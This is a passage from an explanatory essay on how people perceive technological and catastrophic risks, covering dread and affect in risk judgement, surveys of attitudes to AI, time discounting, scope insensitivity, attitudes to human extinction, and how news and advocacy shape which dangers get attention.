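Computers are a better example of fading alarm. Sjöberg recalls that in the early 1980s many office workers worried about what personal computers would do to their jobs. The worry subsided once they found that word processing was easy to learn, although by 1999 Swedes had new worries about viruses and credit card fraud. In the 2026 Chapman survey of American fears, frequent users of AI were less afraid of it, but fear may also keep people from using a technology. Uneventful years of use may reassure people too much if only a later, more powerful version could cause the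 worst harm.

### Judging risk by feeling

Slovic and his colleagues later proposed that people consult their feelings about a hazard when they judge it, and called this shortcut the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by telling people about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had been told nothing about the risks.

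Feelings can also affect how experienced professionals respond to a stated probability. In another experiment published in 2000, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. When they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that he had a 20% chance of doing so. The researchers attributed the difference to people picturing violent patients when they read "20 out of every 100" but not when they read "20%".

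Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The hazards that people thought most beneficial did not seem less risky on average in either 1978 or 2013. In 2013, separate groups judged risks and benefits, so the data couldn't show whether each person's two judgments were linked, but feelings that most people share should still have affected the averages. In *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) found that people's fears were only weakly related to how large they thought various risks were. He also suspects that people usually dread a hazard because they think it is risky, rather than the reverse. The standard dread scale can't settle this because respondents rate whether "people" dread a hazard, not whether they dread it themselves.

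Strong feelings can also make people give little thought to how likely a harm is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. His evidence included an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the typical (median) answers.

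| | 1% chance | 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times as much |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times as much |

When the chance of a shock rose 99-fold, the amount students would pay to avoid it rose by less than 50%. If people react to a feared technology in the same way, halving the chance of an accident will hardly reassure them. The evidence is not secure, however, because Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed in 2018 to reproduce another experiment from the same article, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star.

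Sjöberg also reports from surveys that once people consider an accident possible at all, its severity matters more to them than its probability. Some opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s said openly that they rejected the risk of an accident, however unlikely it was. They took this position deliberately and may have known the odds.

### Where does AI fall on these dimensions?

AI seems to be a new, poorly understood and possibly uncontrollable hazard, but the main recent studies have not asked people to rate it on those qualities. Philipp Brauner and colleagues instead give people many short descriptions of what AI might do and ask the same few questions about each. Their plots look much like Slovic's map of hazards, as *Mapping acceptance* notes, but the axes are different. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) explains that researchers use ratings because the probabilities and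 consequences of something as varied as AI are hard to work out.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated 71 statements about AI's future role in areas such as medicine, art, politics and war. They judged each outcome's likelihood, risk and benefit, and how good or bad it would be overall. They considered many of the outcomes likely, but often also risky and of limited benefit. Across the statements, overall ratings rose with perceived benefit (a weight of 0.710) and fell with perceived risk (−0.504), which together explained 96% of the variation. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. That isn't probability neglect, because someone can reasonably think an outcome would be bad without expecting it to happen.

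*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public's answers with those of 119 academic experts on AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. In their overall judgment, the experts gave risk a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit. These weights depend on the statistical model, and the public's ratio is about 0.7 rather than 0.5 when calculated from the German study's figures. Like nuclear engineers, the experts were judging their own field, and the difference alone doesn't show who is right.

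*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticizes most studies for measuring how risky people think AI is in general, rather than what they think the risk consists of. Two people could give AI the same high risk rating, one because they worry about lost jobs and the other because they worry about human extinction. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the influences on perceived risk, but finds little systematic research on how people form their views.

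There is even less research on the most feared kind of AI, artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of mental work. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024, and found that it was almost absent. The existing ratings therefore mostly cover medical software, driverless cars or "AI" in general, and they can't show whether people dread a future AI catastrophe in the way they dreaded nuclear power.

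### How much do the dimensions explain?

In 2013 the nine qualities accounted for 82% of the differences between hazards in average perceived risk. Sjöberg objects that they explain only about 20% of the variation in individual answers. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he called the higher figures a "statistical illusion" produced by averaging.

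An invented example shows how averaging does this. Suppose that differences between hazards give the ratings a variance of 1, and that disagreement between people about the same hazard adds a variance of 3. A model that captures 80% of the differences between hazards, and nothing else, then explains

0.8 / (1 + 3) = 20%

of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging over 75 people divides the disagreement by 75, and the same model now explains

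0.8 / (1 + 3/75) ≈ 77%.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The dimensions may explain why most people consider nuclear power riskier than bicycles without explaining much about why one person fears it more than her neighbour does. The 96% in the German AI study is also based on averages, and would be much lower for individuals.

Sjöberg could explain about 65% of the individual differences over nuclear waste by people's attitude to nuclear power, how severe they thought the consequences would be, how risky they considered radiation, and whether they tended to rate all risks as high or low. Critics reply that some of these come close to asking the same question twice, which he denies. Even if the questions are distinct, explaining fear of nuclear waste by fear of radiation leaves the fear of radiation unexplained. The general tendency to see risk everywhere may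 be more informative, and *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others. In defence of the older approach, *Participant-focused analysis* argues that the classic dimensions may also account for differences between people, if researchers analyse the ratings person by person and consider social background.

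### Do world-views decide what people fear?

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued instead that people fear dangers when doing so supports their idea of how society should work. Egalitarians, who distrust large companies, worry about industrial pollution. Individualists, who value free markets, play down such risks because taking them seriously would invite regulation. On this account, a technology, whether new or old, alarms people when it seems to favor a way of life they oppose.

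The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2009 with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which few Americans knew much about. Some of the roughly 1,800 participants read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits, and the rest read nothing. People with opposite world-views had similar opinions if they had not read the account, but those who had read it were divided. More than four in five of the readers who favoured individualism and hierarchy thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with fewer than one in four of those who favoured equality and community. If this holds for other technologies, telling the public more about a new one could divide people without making them more or less worried overall.

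In large surveys, world-views predict much less. Sjöberg estimates that they explain about 5% of the individual variation in perceived risk, while the psychometric qualities explain 20%. The two findings are compatible, because world-views may matter a great deal for a few politically contested technologies but hardly at all for skiing or surgery.

A 2026 study examined another part of people's world-views, their beliefs about the end of the world. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then a preregistered main study with 1,409. The participants included Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They considered economic, environmental, geopolitical and societal risks, and technological ones such as AI. They also said how near the end of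 the world felt, what would cause it, whether they had any control over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

About one in three Americans believed that the world would end in their lifetime. They saw global risks as more severe than other people did, feared them more and were more willing to take costly action against them. But people who thought that God would end the world to fulfil a prophecy were less willing to take such action. World-views can therefore affect both how large people think a danger is and what they want done about it.

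This only partly supports the cultural account. Douglas and Wildavsky predict that a world-view makes people worry more about some dangers and less about others, but people who believed that the end is near were more concerned about climate change, pandemics and AI alike. That looks more like the general sensitivity to risk that Sjöberg describes. Fear of these dangers could also be what leads people to believe that the end is near.

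### Do lay people count things that death tolls leave out?

Slovic viewed the gap between experts and the public more sympathetically. In *Perception of risk*, he argued that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they also consider whether a risk is voluntary, could cause a catastrophe or threatens future generations.

This defence works better for imposed risks than for dread. People can object to having a risk imposed on them without miscounting the deaths, but dread may only repeat the judgement that a hazard is risky, which is no further reason to give it more weight. Dread may also come from a vivid image that would fade if people looked at the odds, and the usual rating scales cannot distinguish that reaction from a considered objection.

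Newness can justify caution even if only deaths count, because a short safety record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a technology has a constant yearly chance *q* of causing a catastrophe and has caused none in *n* years. The largest *q* that gives at least a 5% chance of such a record is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 3% a year after 100 years but 26% after ten. The first accident with a new technology can also reveal more than an accident with an old one. Slovic pointed out that a train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people understand how railways fail, while a small accident in a poorly understood system can be a sign that worse ones will follow.

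## Why do distant and very large losses arouse so little concern?

People can think a danger likely and still worry little about it if it lies decades ahead, or if it would kill more people than anyone can picture. The worst predicted effects of new technologies often have both features. Climate change is the case researchers have studied most, and there the evidence is weak for the popular explanation that people see distant dangers as somebody else's problem.

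### How much does a future loss count?

Most people would rather lose $100 in ten years than lose it today. Economists call this discounting, and their usual model shrinks a loss by the same percentage for every year of delay. If the loss is *L*, the yearly rate is *r* and the delay is *t* years, the loss counts today as

*L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of a loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 100 years away counts for about 5% as much as the same loss today, and the deaths of 8 billion people in 500 years would count as about 3,000 deaths today.

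Discounting future money makes sense because about $5 invested today at 3% a year will grow to $100 in a century, enough to pay for $100 of damage then. Nobody can invest lives this way, and many philosophers deny that a death matters less just because it happens later.

People's actual choices often fit a different curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. This is hyperbolic discounting, and its simplest formula is

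*L* / (1 + *kt*),

where *k* measures how impatient someone is. The table shows how much of a loss remains under each formula.

| Delay | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 83% |
| 10 years | 74% | 33% |
| 30 years | 41% | 14% |
| 100 years | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 500 years | 0.00004% | 1% |

Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds just because time passes. Suppose a town could pay $100 million in ten years to prevent a flood that would do $150 million of damage five years after that. With *k* at 0.2, the payment counts today as $33 million and the flood as $37.5 million, so the town plans to pay. Ten years later, the payment counts in full, but the flood is still five years off and counts as only $75 million, so the town backs out. An exponential discounter at 3% would pay on both dates.

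Hyperbolic discounting can therefore explain why people put off precautions they meant to take. It does less to explain why they neglect catastrophes centuries away, since at that distance the hyperbolic curve in the table discounts the loss much less than the exponential one does. Neither curve explains much if the danger is near. At 3% a year, a disaster in 2050 still counts in 2026 for about half its full size, so people who ignore it must be discounting more steeply or have some other reason.

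One reason distant losses arouse little concern is doubt that they will happen, which is easy to confuse with discounting. Someone who is certain of a disaster in 100 years and discounts at 3% a year gives it about 5% of its full weight. So does someone who doesn't discount but thinks the disaster has a 5% chance of happening. Both would pay about the same to prevent it, but only the second would pay more after seeing evidence that it was more likely. Doubt can also grow with delay. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody finds a solution, the chance that the danger remains after 100 years is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. The Stern Review's 0.1% was a discount for this kind of doubt, about whether future generations would exist.

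### Do distant dangers feel unreal?

Psychologists have also studied how remote a danger feels, which they call psychological distance. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* lists four kinds. A danger can be distant in time or in space, threaten people unlike oneself, or be hypothetical, meaning it may never happen. The last kind is close to ordinary doubt, so a person who calls a danger "distant" may only mean it is improbable.

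According to construal-level theory, people think about near things concretely and distant things abstractly. Someone expecting a flood this weekend thinks about sandbags, while someone expecting floods in 2080 thinks about "climate impacts". Several studies cited in *Climate Change From a Distance* found that people were less concerned about climate change when it seemed more remote. Many campaigners concluded that they should present it as local and immediate.

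*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, according to the theory, making climate change feel closer should change how people reach a decision but not make them more willing to act. For example, a homeowner who thinks about the climate in the abstract may be guided by her principles, but once she thinks about it concretely she may notice what a new heating system costs.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. The assumption that they see it as distant was therefore also mostly wrong. The review covered 27 opinion polls from around the world, according to the psychologist Ben Newell in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). Even in 1997, almost half of American respondents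 believed that climate change had begun. People who saw it as more distant did not consistently do less about it, and in some studies those who thought it would harm people far away were more willing to support action.

The review also examined 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed, and found very little evidence that this led people to do more. For instance, videos about local damage had no different effect on people's intentions from videos about damage elsewhere. Newell notes that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, almost certainly because of the bushfires of 2019–20. He doubts that it helps to call this a fall in psychological distance.

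Other researchers still defend the idea. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing views about the climate. Making climate change feel closer did the most to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. Support for climate policies rose most when people felt more connected to other generations. These results concern beliefs and policy support, so they could hold even if people's own behaviour hardly changes. According to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, people are also still more likely to expect harm to others than to themselves.

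None of this shows how people think about a catastrophe caused by AI or an engineered virus. People who say that climate change is already here can point to heatwaves and fires, but these other disasters are still hypothetical. Distance might therefore affect concern about them more, though this would have to be studied separately.

### Do people care more when more is at stake?

In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told different groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Researchers call this weak response to the number of deaths insensitivity to scope. Kahneman later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and base their answer on how that image makes them feel.

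Peter Diamond and colleagues similarly found that people did not offer significantly different amounts to protect 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres of wilderness. Such surveys use contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Courts and governments have used it to value environmental damage. Exxon, which faced claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the bird study and had an interest in showing that the method was unreliable.

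The result doesn't have to mean that people ignore numbers. Each group heard only one number, so nobody knowingly offered the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. A person with $80 to spare might offer all of it in either case. The questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of the bird population, and even the largest number came to only about 2%. It is also unclear how much more people should have offered to save more birds. A commenter on the essay *Scope insensitivity* points out that a few saved birds may breed until they fill their habitat, so the benefit need not grow in proportion to the number saved.

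Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, disputed the claim that there were few independent tests beyond those by Exxon and Kahneman, and counted more than 30. In a later study, *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but their main test was ambiguous. So although people in the bird study almost ignored a hundredfold difference, the study doesn't show that people usually do.

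### Numbing to mass death

Slovic thinks people respond to deaths in a similar way, and he calls this psychophysical numbing. A candle makes a large difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. Likewise, one death can shock people who would barely notice the difference between 5,000 deaths and 5,001. In a 1997 experiment, Slovic and colleagues described a plan to supply clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp. People supported it more when told the camp held 11,000 refugees than when told it held 250,000. The plan saved the same number of lives in both cases, so people seem to have responded to the proportion saved.

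Another well-known result is less certain. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate part of $5 they had earned. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect.

An invented example shows how much numbing could matter for extinction. Suppose people's concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, so that 100 times as many deaths cause 10 times as much concern. The 40,000 people who die on American roads each year then count as 200, and the deaths of all 340 million Americans count as about 18,400. The two dangers tie when

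18,400 × *p* = 200,

which gives a yearly probability *p* of about 1.1%. When every death counted equally, the tie came at 0.012%. Someone with this response would need extinction to be about 90 times as likely before it troubled them as much as road crashes. Nobody has established that concern follows a square root, and the exponent makes a great difference to the answer.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

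In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end humanity's whole future.

Schubert and colleagues tested his guess. They reported 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and the student body at Oxford, although the samples they describe add up to 2,485. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% considered human extinction bad. Asked how strongly it needs to be prevented, they gave an average rating of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to think that work to reduce the risk deserved funding more than other areas of government, such as education and health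 care (an average of 5.4, where 4 was neutral). Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, but their answers don't suggest indifference.

In the main studies, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% as worst. The researchers then asked the people who gave this ranking whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

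Of the 257 people in the British sample who saw this version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw a version in which the victims were zebras, or one in which the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover if anyone survived. A fourth was told that, unless humanity went extinct, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

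| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation among Americans. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future that extinction would prevent. They had designed the zebra and sterilisation versions to make the immediate suffering less prominent, and the reminder to bring the future to mind.

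People could give the original answer without any numbing. Someone who counts every present death equally will also see the step from 0% to 80% as the greater one, because it involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%. This person differs from Parfit in how much they value people who would otherwise live later. The reminder may have shown participants something they had overlooked, but they may also have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

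People who scored higher on a test of whether they reflect before answering were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more thought might lead others to agree, though the correlation doesn't establish that. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who saw the original version of the question and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. This belief may have led them to the cause, or they may have picked it up afterwards from other supporters.

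Later work suggests that people do value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population lasting a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction, and the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

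A 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.05% a year. For the United States alone, that means roughly 174,000 expected deaths a year, over four times as many as road crashes cause but far fewer than heart disease causes. People who give this estimate can therefore rank some other problems above extinction without contradicting themselves, if they count only people alive today. The low ranking is much harder to defend if they also count future generations.

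### The tragedy of the uncommons

Individual psychology may be only part of the explanation. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Wiener also blames weak incentives. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more while everyone bears the loss. Societies can learn to prevent this, partly because they get warnings, such as smaller catches and higher prices as fish become scarce. In a 2005 book review, Wiener noted that some catastrophes may strike suddenly, without such warnings and with little or no chance to respond.

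He gives three reasons why people neglect rare global catastrophes. They have no experience of such events to learn from, they become numb to mass death, and the law does too little to deter those who create the risk. The last reason applies even when people judge the risk correctly. Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion, and its work has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the damage also destroyed the courts, the company might pay nothing.

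When one country reduces a global risk, everyone benefits, including countries that contribute nothing, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Institutions could therefore do too little about a possible catastrophe even if people worry about it and judge its likelihood correctly.

Wiener predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes and less about dangers with memorable examples. AI does not clearly fit this pattern. In the German survey described earlier, the public saw greater risks in AI than academic experts did, but the survey covered many everyday uses and did not measure concern about extinction separately. Wiener had also acknowledged in a 2005 review that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks.

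The same review shows how public indifference can enter a formal calculation. The American judge Richard Posner valued each life lost in an extremely unlikely catastrophe at $50,000, assuming that people would pay almost nothing to avoid such events. US regulators were then using about $7 million per life. Posner used the low figure to show that precautions were worthwhile even at that value, but the figure incorporates the same public neglect that the calculation is supposed to reveal.

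Wiener does not conclude that every imaginable catastrophe deserves action. The lower the probability people are willing to consider, the more scenarios they have to choose between. Precautions can also create new dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might make the collision worse. He thinks the best argument for acting early, stronger than uncertainty alone, is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe of this kind after it happens.

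### The 2025 message trial

If people neglect rare catastrophes for the reasons Wiener gives, warnings about extinction should persuade them less than warnings about familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared such warnings about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 short messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the messages in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

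Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want public pressure for regulation, which they hope will begin with everyday harms and later cover catastrophic ones. This gave them a reason to look for whichever message works best, and the result went against the kind of warning that had moved them personally. The result also supports the campaign strategy they recommend, and the paper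 doesn't include a statement about funding or competing interests.

The trial can only rank messages against each other. Every group got a message, so it can't show whether warnings about extinction make people more willing to act, less willing or neither. It also recorded what people said would move them, not whether they signed anything. With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can distort the average, as happened with mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist lowered the score.

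Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging more with subjects that relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. Wiener's account would also predict the low score for extinction, but ordinary doubt could explain it too. A person who thinks that AI will never kill everyone has no reason to sign a petition about that risk, even if she understands large numbers well.

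Numbing alone would not explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, since these weapons also threaten mass death. The result may favor Wiener's point about experience, because people have historical images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the researchers thought that current security fears had probably raised the score, and a trial that varies the whole message at once can't separate the effect of a disaster's size from the effects of its likelihood, date or familiarity.

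## How do the news, advocates and institutions choose which dangers get noticed?

Nobody has time to investigate every danger, so most people learn which ones to think about from journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, who mention only a small fraction of them. Since the 1970s, social scientists have offered four main explanations of how this selection works and why attention to a danger can rise or fall while the danger itself stays the same. The explanations differ on what drives the change and whether it is a mistake.

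### News coverage and actual deaths

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It includes 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of US deaths. Among these, heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

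The terrorism figure is so high partly because terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year, about 0.0007% of the deaths from the 15 causes. Its share of the articles was about 12%, or 18,000 times as large. If terrorism had killed 3,000 people, roughly as many as on 11 September 2001, the same 12% would have been a little under 100 times its share of deaths. Acisu (2025), in notes on the method published under the same title, says that the count also included articles about terrorism in conflicts abroad. Reports on the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 would have raised the coverage without adding to the American deaths. But this cannot explain why heart disease got so little coverage. A check of more than 200 American news sources also gave similar results.

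Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found this mismatch in 1979, when they compared causes of death with the coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. In 2018 a student, Owen Shen, compared deaths with articles in the *New York Times* and *The Guardian*. According to Nieman Lab (2019), he found that terrorism's share of coverage was 3,900 times its share of deaths. The ratio was 31 for homicide and about a tenth for heart disease. The rise from 3,900 to 18,000 doesn't show that the news has become more distorted, since the two projects used different newspapers and years.

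Editors have good reasons not to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day. Readers also prefer stories about murders and disasters, and news organisations need readers. Our World in Data found that the three outlets covered much the same causes despite their political differences, which suggests that shared commercial pressures and ideas about what counts as news matter more than ideology.

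The effect of coverage on readers is harder to show. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned that crime would affect them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. But people who already worry about crime may seek out more news about it, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods may both worry more and read more. Pachur found that people's rankings of causes of death mostly don't follow the coverage, so the news may affect people's worry and attention more than their sense of how likely a danger is.

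### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in American domestic problems follows a regular cycle and often has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. It has five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and alarms some experts, but most people ignore it. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are later.
2. Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
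3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Driving less would reduce smog, for example, but millions of people benefit from their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. Meanwhile, another problem is usually entering the second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Organisations founded during the alarm usually survive and continue to work on it.

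Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle, usually those with three features. They seriously harm only a minority, often less than 15% of the population. They result from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. And they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. While television showed riots every night, people paid attention to their causes, but interest fell sharply once the riots, or at least the reports of them, stopped.

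The theory predicts that attention will fall even if nobody has solved the problem, but that it will stay higher on average than it was before the alarm. Researchers can check the second prediction, but the rest of the theory is harder to test because its stages can last any length of time and old problems can come back.

Later writers often use a simpler version. In The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes describes how a shooting sets off a surge of news coverage, which then dies down unless new events keep journalists interested. This version omits the third stage, in which people discover the cost of a solution, and so keeps little of the theory beyond the observation that news coverage fades.

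### Competition for limited space

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave a different reason for the decline. They treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, parliaments and other places where people discuss problems have limited room, which Hilgartner and Bosk called carrying capacity. People promoting different problems compete for that room, and they need continuing drama to win and keep it. Attention in one place can also lead to attention in another. For instance, a newspaper investigation may prompt a parliamentary hearing, which gives the newspapers something new to report.

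The attention a danger gets in the news depends partly on what else is happening. If a newspaper has room for ten long stories a week and a war takes up four, four other subjects must drop out, even if readers are still as interested in them and nobody has learned anything new about what they would cost to solve. People may or may not also worry less about the dangers that were dropped.

According to Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most remain on the margins. Global warming joined the first group in 1988. Scientists had warned about it for years with little public response, until an unusually hot, dry summer in the United States made their warnings more dramatic.

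The idea of limited space fits newspapers and parliamentary timetables well, but it fits the internet less well because websites can add pages almost without limit. Readers still have limited time, but researchers can't measure the limit on their attention as easily as they can count newspaper pages.

### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some events that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while hazards proven to kill, such as smoking and indoor radon, cause little. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal, and argued that this happens in two stages.

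In the first stage, information spreads. Scientists assess an accident, an agency issues a statement about it, journalists report it, and friends and campaign groups discuss it. Each picks out part of the information, interprets it and passes on an altered version. Kasperson and colleagues expected alarm to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree, or when the reports are dramatic or bring to mind a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud.

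The selection can begin with experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that could cause cancer. The public was anxious about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those. It knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air, but journalists and politicians heard from the start about the food and water but not the air.

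In the second stage, people's responses to the danger have consequences of their own. Switzerland once destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor, so the extra checks may have increased the physical danger. The accident probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

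Some experimental evidence supports the first stage. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 study in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about a controversial topic along a chain of people. The message changed as it travelled, in ways that amplified the risk. But the experiment didn't include the editors, officials and campaigners who matter in a real scare.

Kasperson and colleagues called their work a framework and did not claim that it could predict which risks would cause alarm. It can describe any reaction afterwards as either amplification or its opposite, attenuation. They also rejected the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one, because an event's social consequences are part of its harm. That is reasonable for Three Mile Island, where those consequences were large. But they still needed a standard to say that people underreact to radon,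 and they used expert assessment. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped fund the work, and Nevada, which might have had to host nuclear waste, had an interest in showing that public fear has real economic costs.

### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives campaigners and social pressure a larger role. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein argue that a claim about a danger can spread because people who hear it often find it more plausible and so repeat it. They call this an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the shortcut of judging by what comes easily to mind.

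Worry about a danger spreads partly because people rely on each other for information. Few people can analyse water samples, so if several neighbours say that a site is poisonous, it is sensible to believe them. Worry also spreads because people care about their reputations. A resident who privately doubts the danger may say nothing, or pretend to agree, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Her neighbours then assume she is worried too, and as doubters fall silent, others find it harder to hold on to their own doubts.

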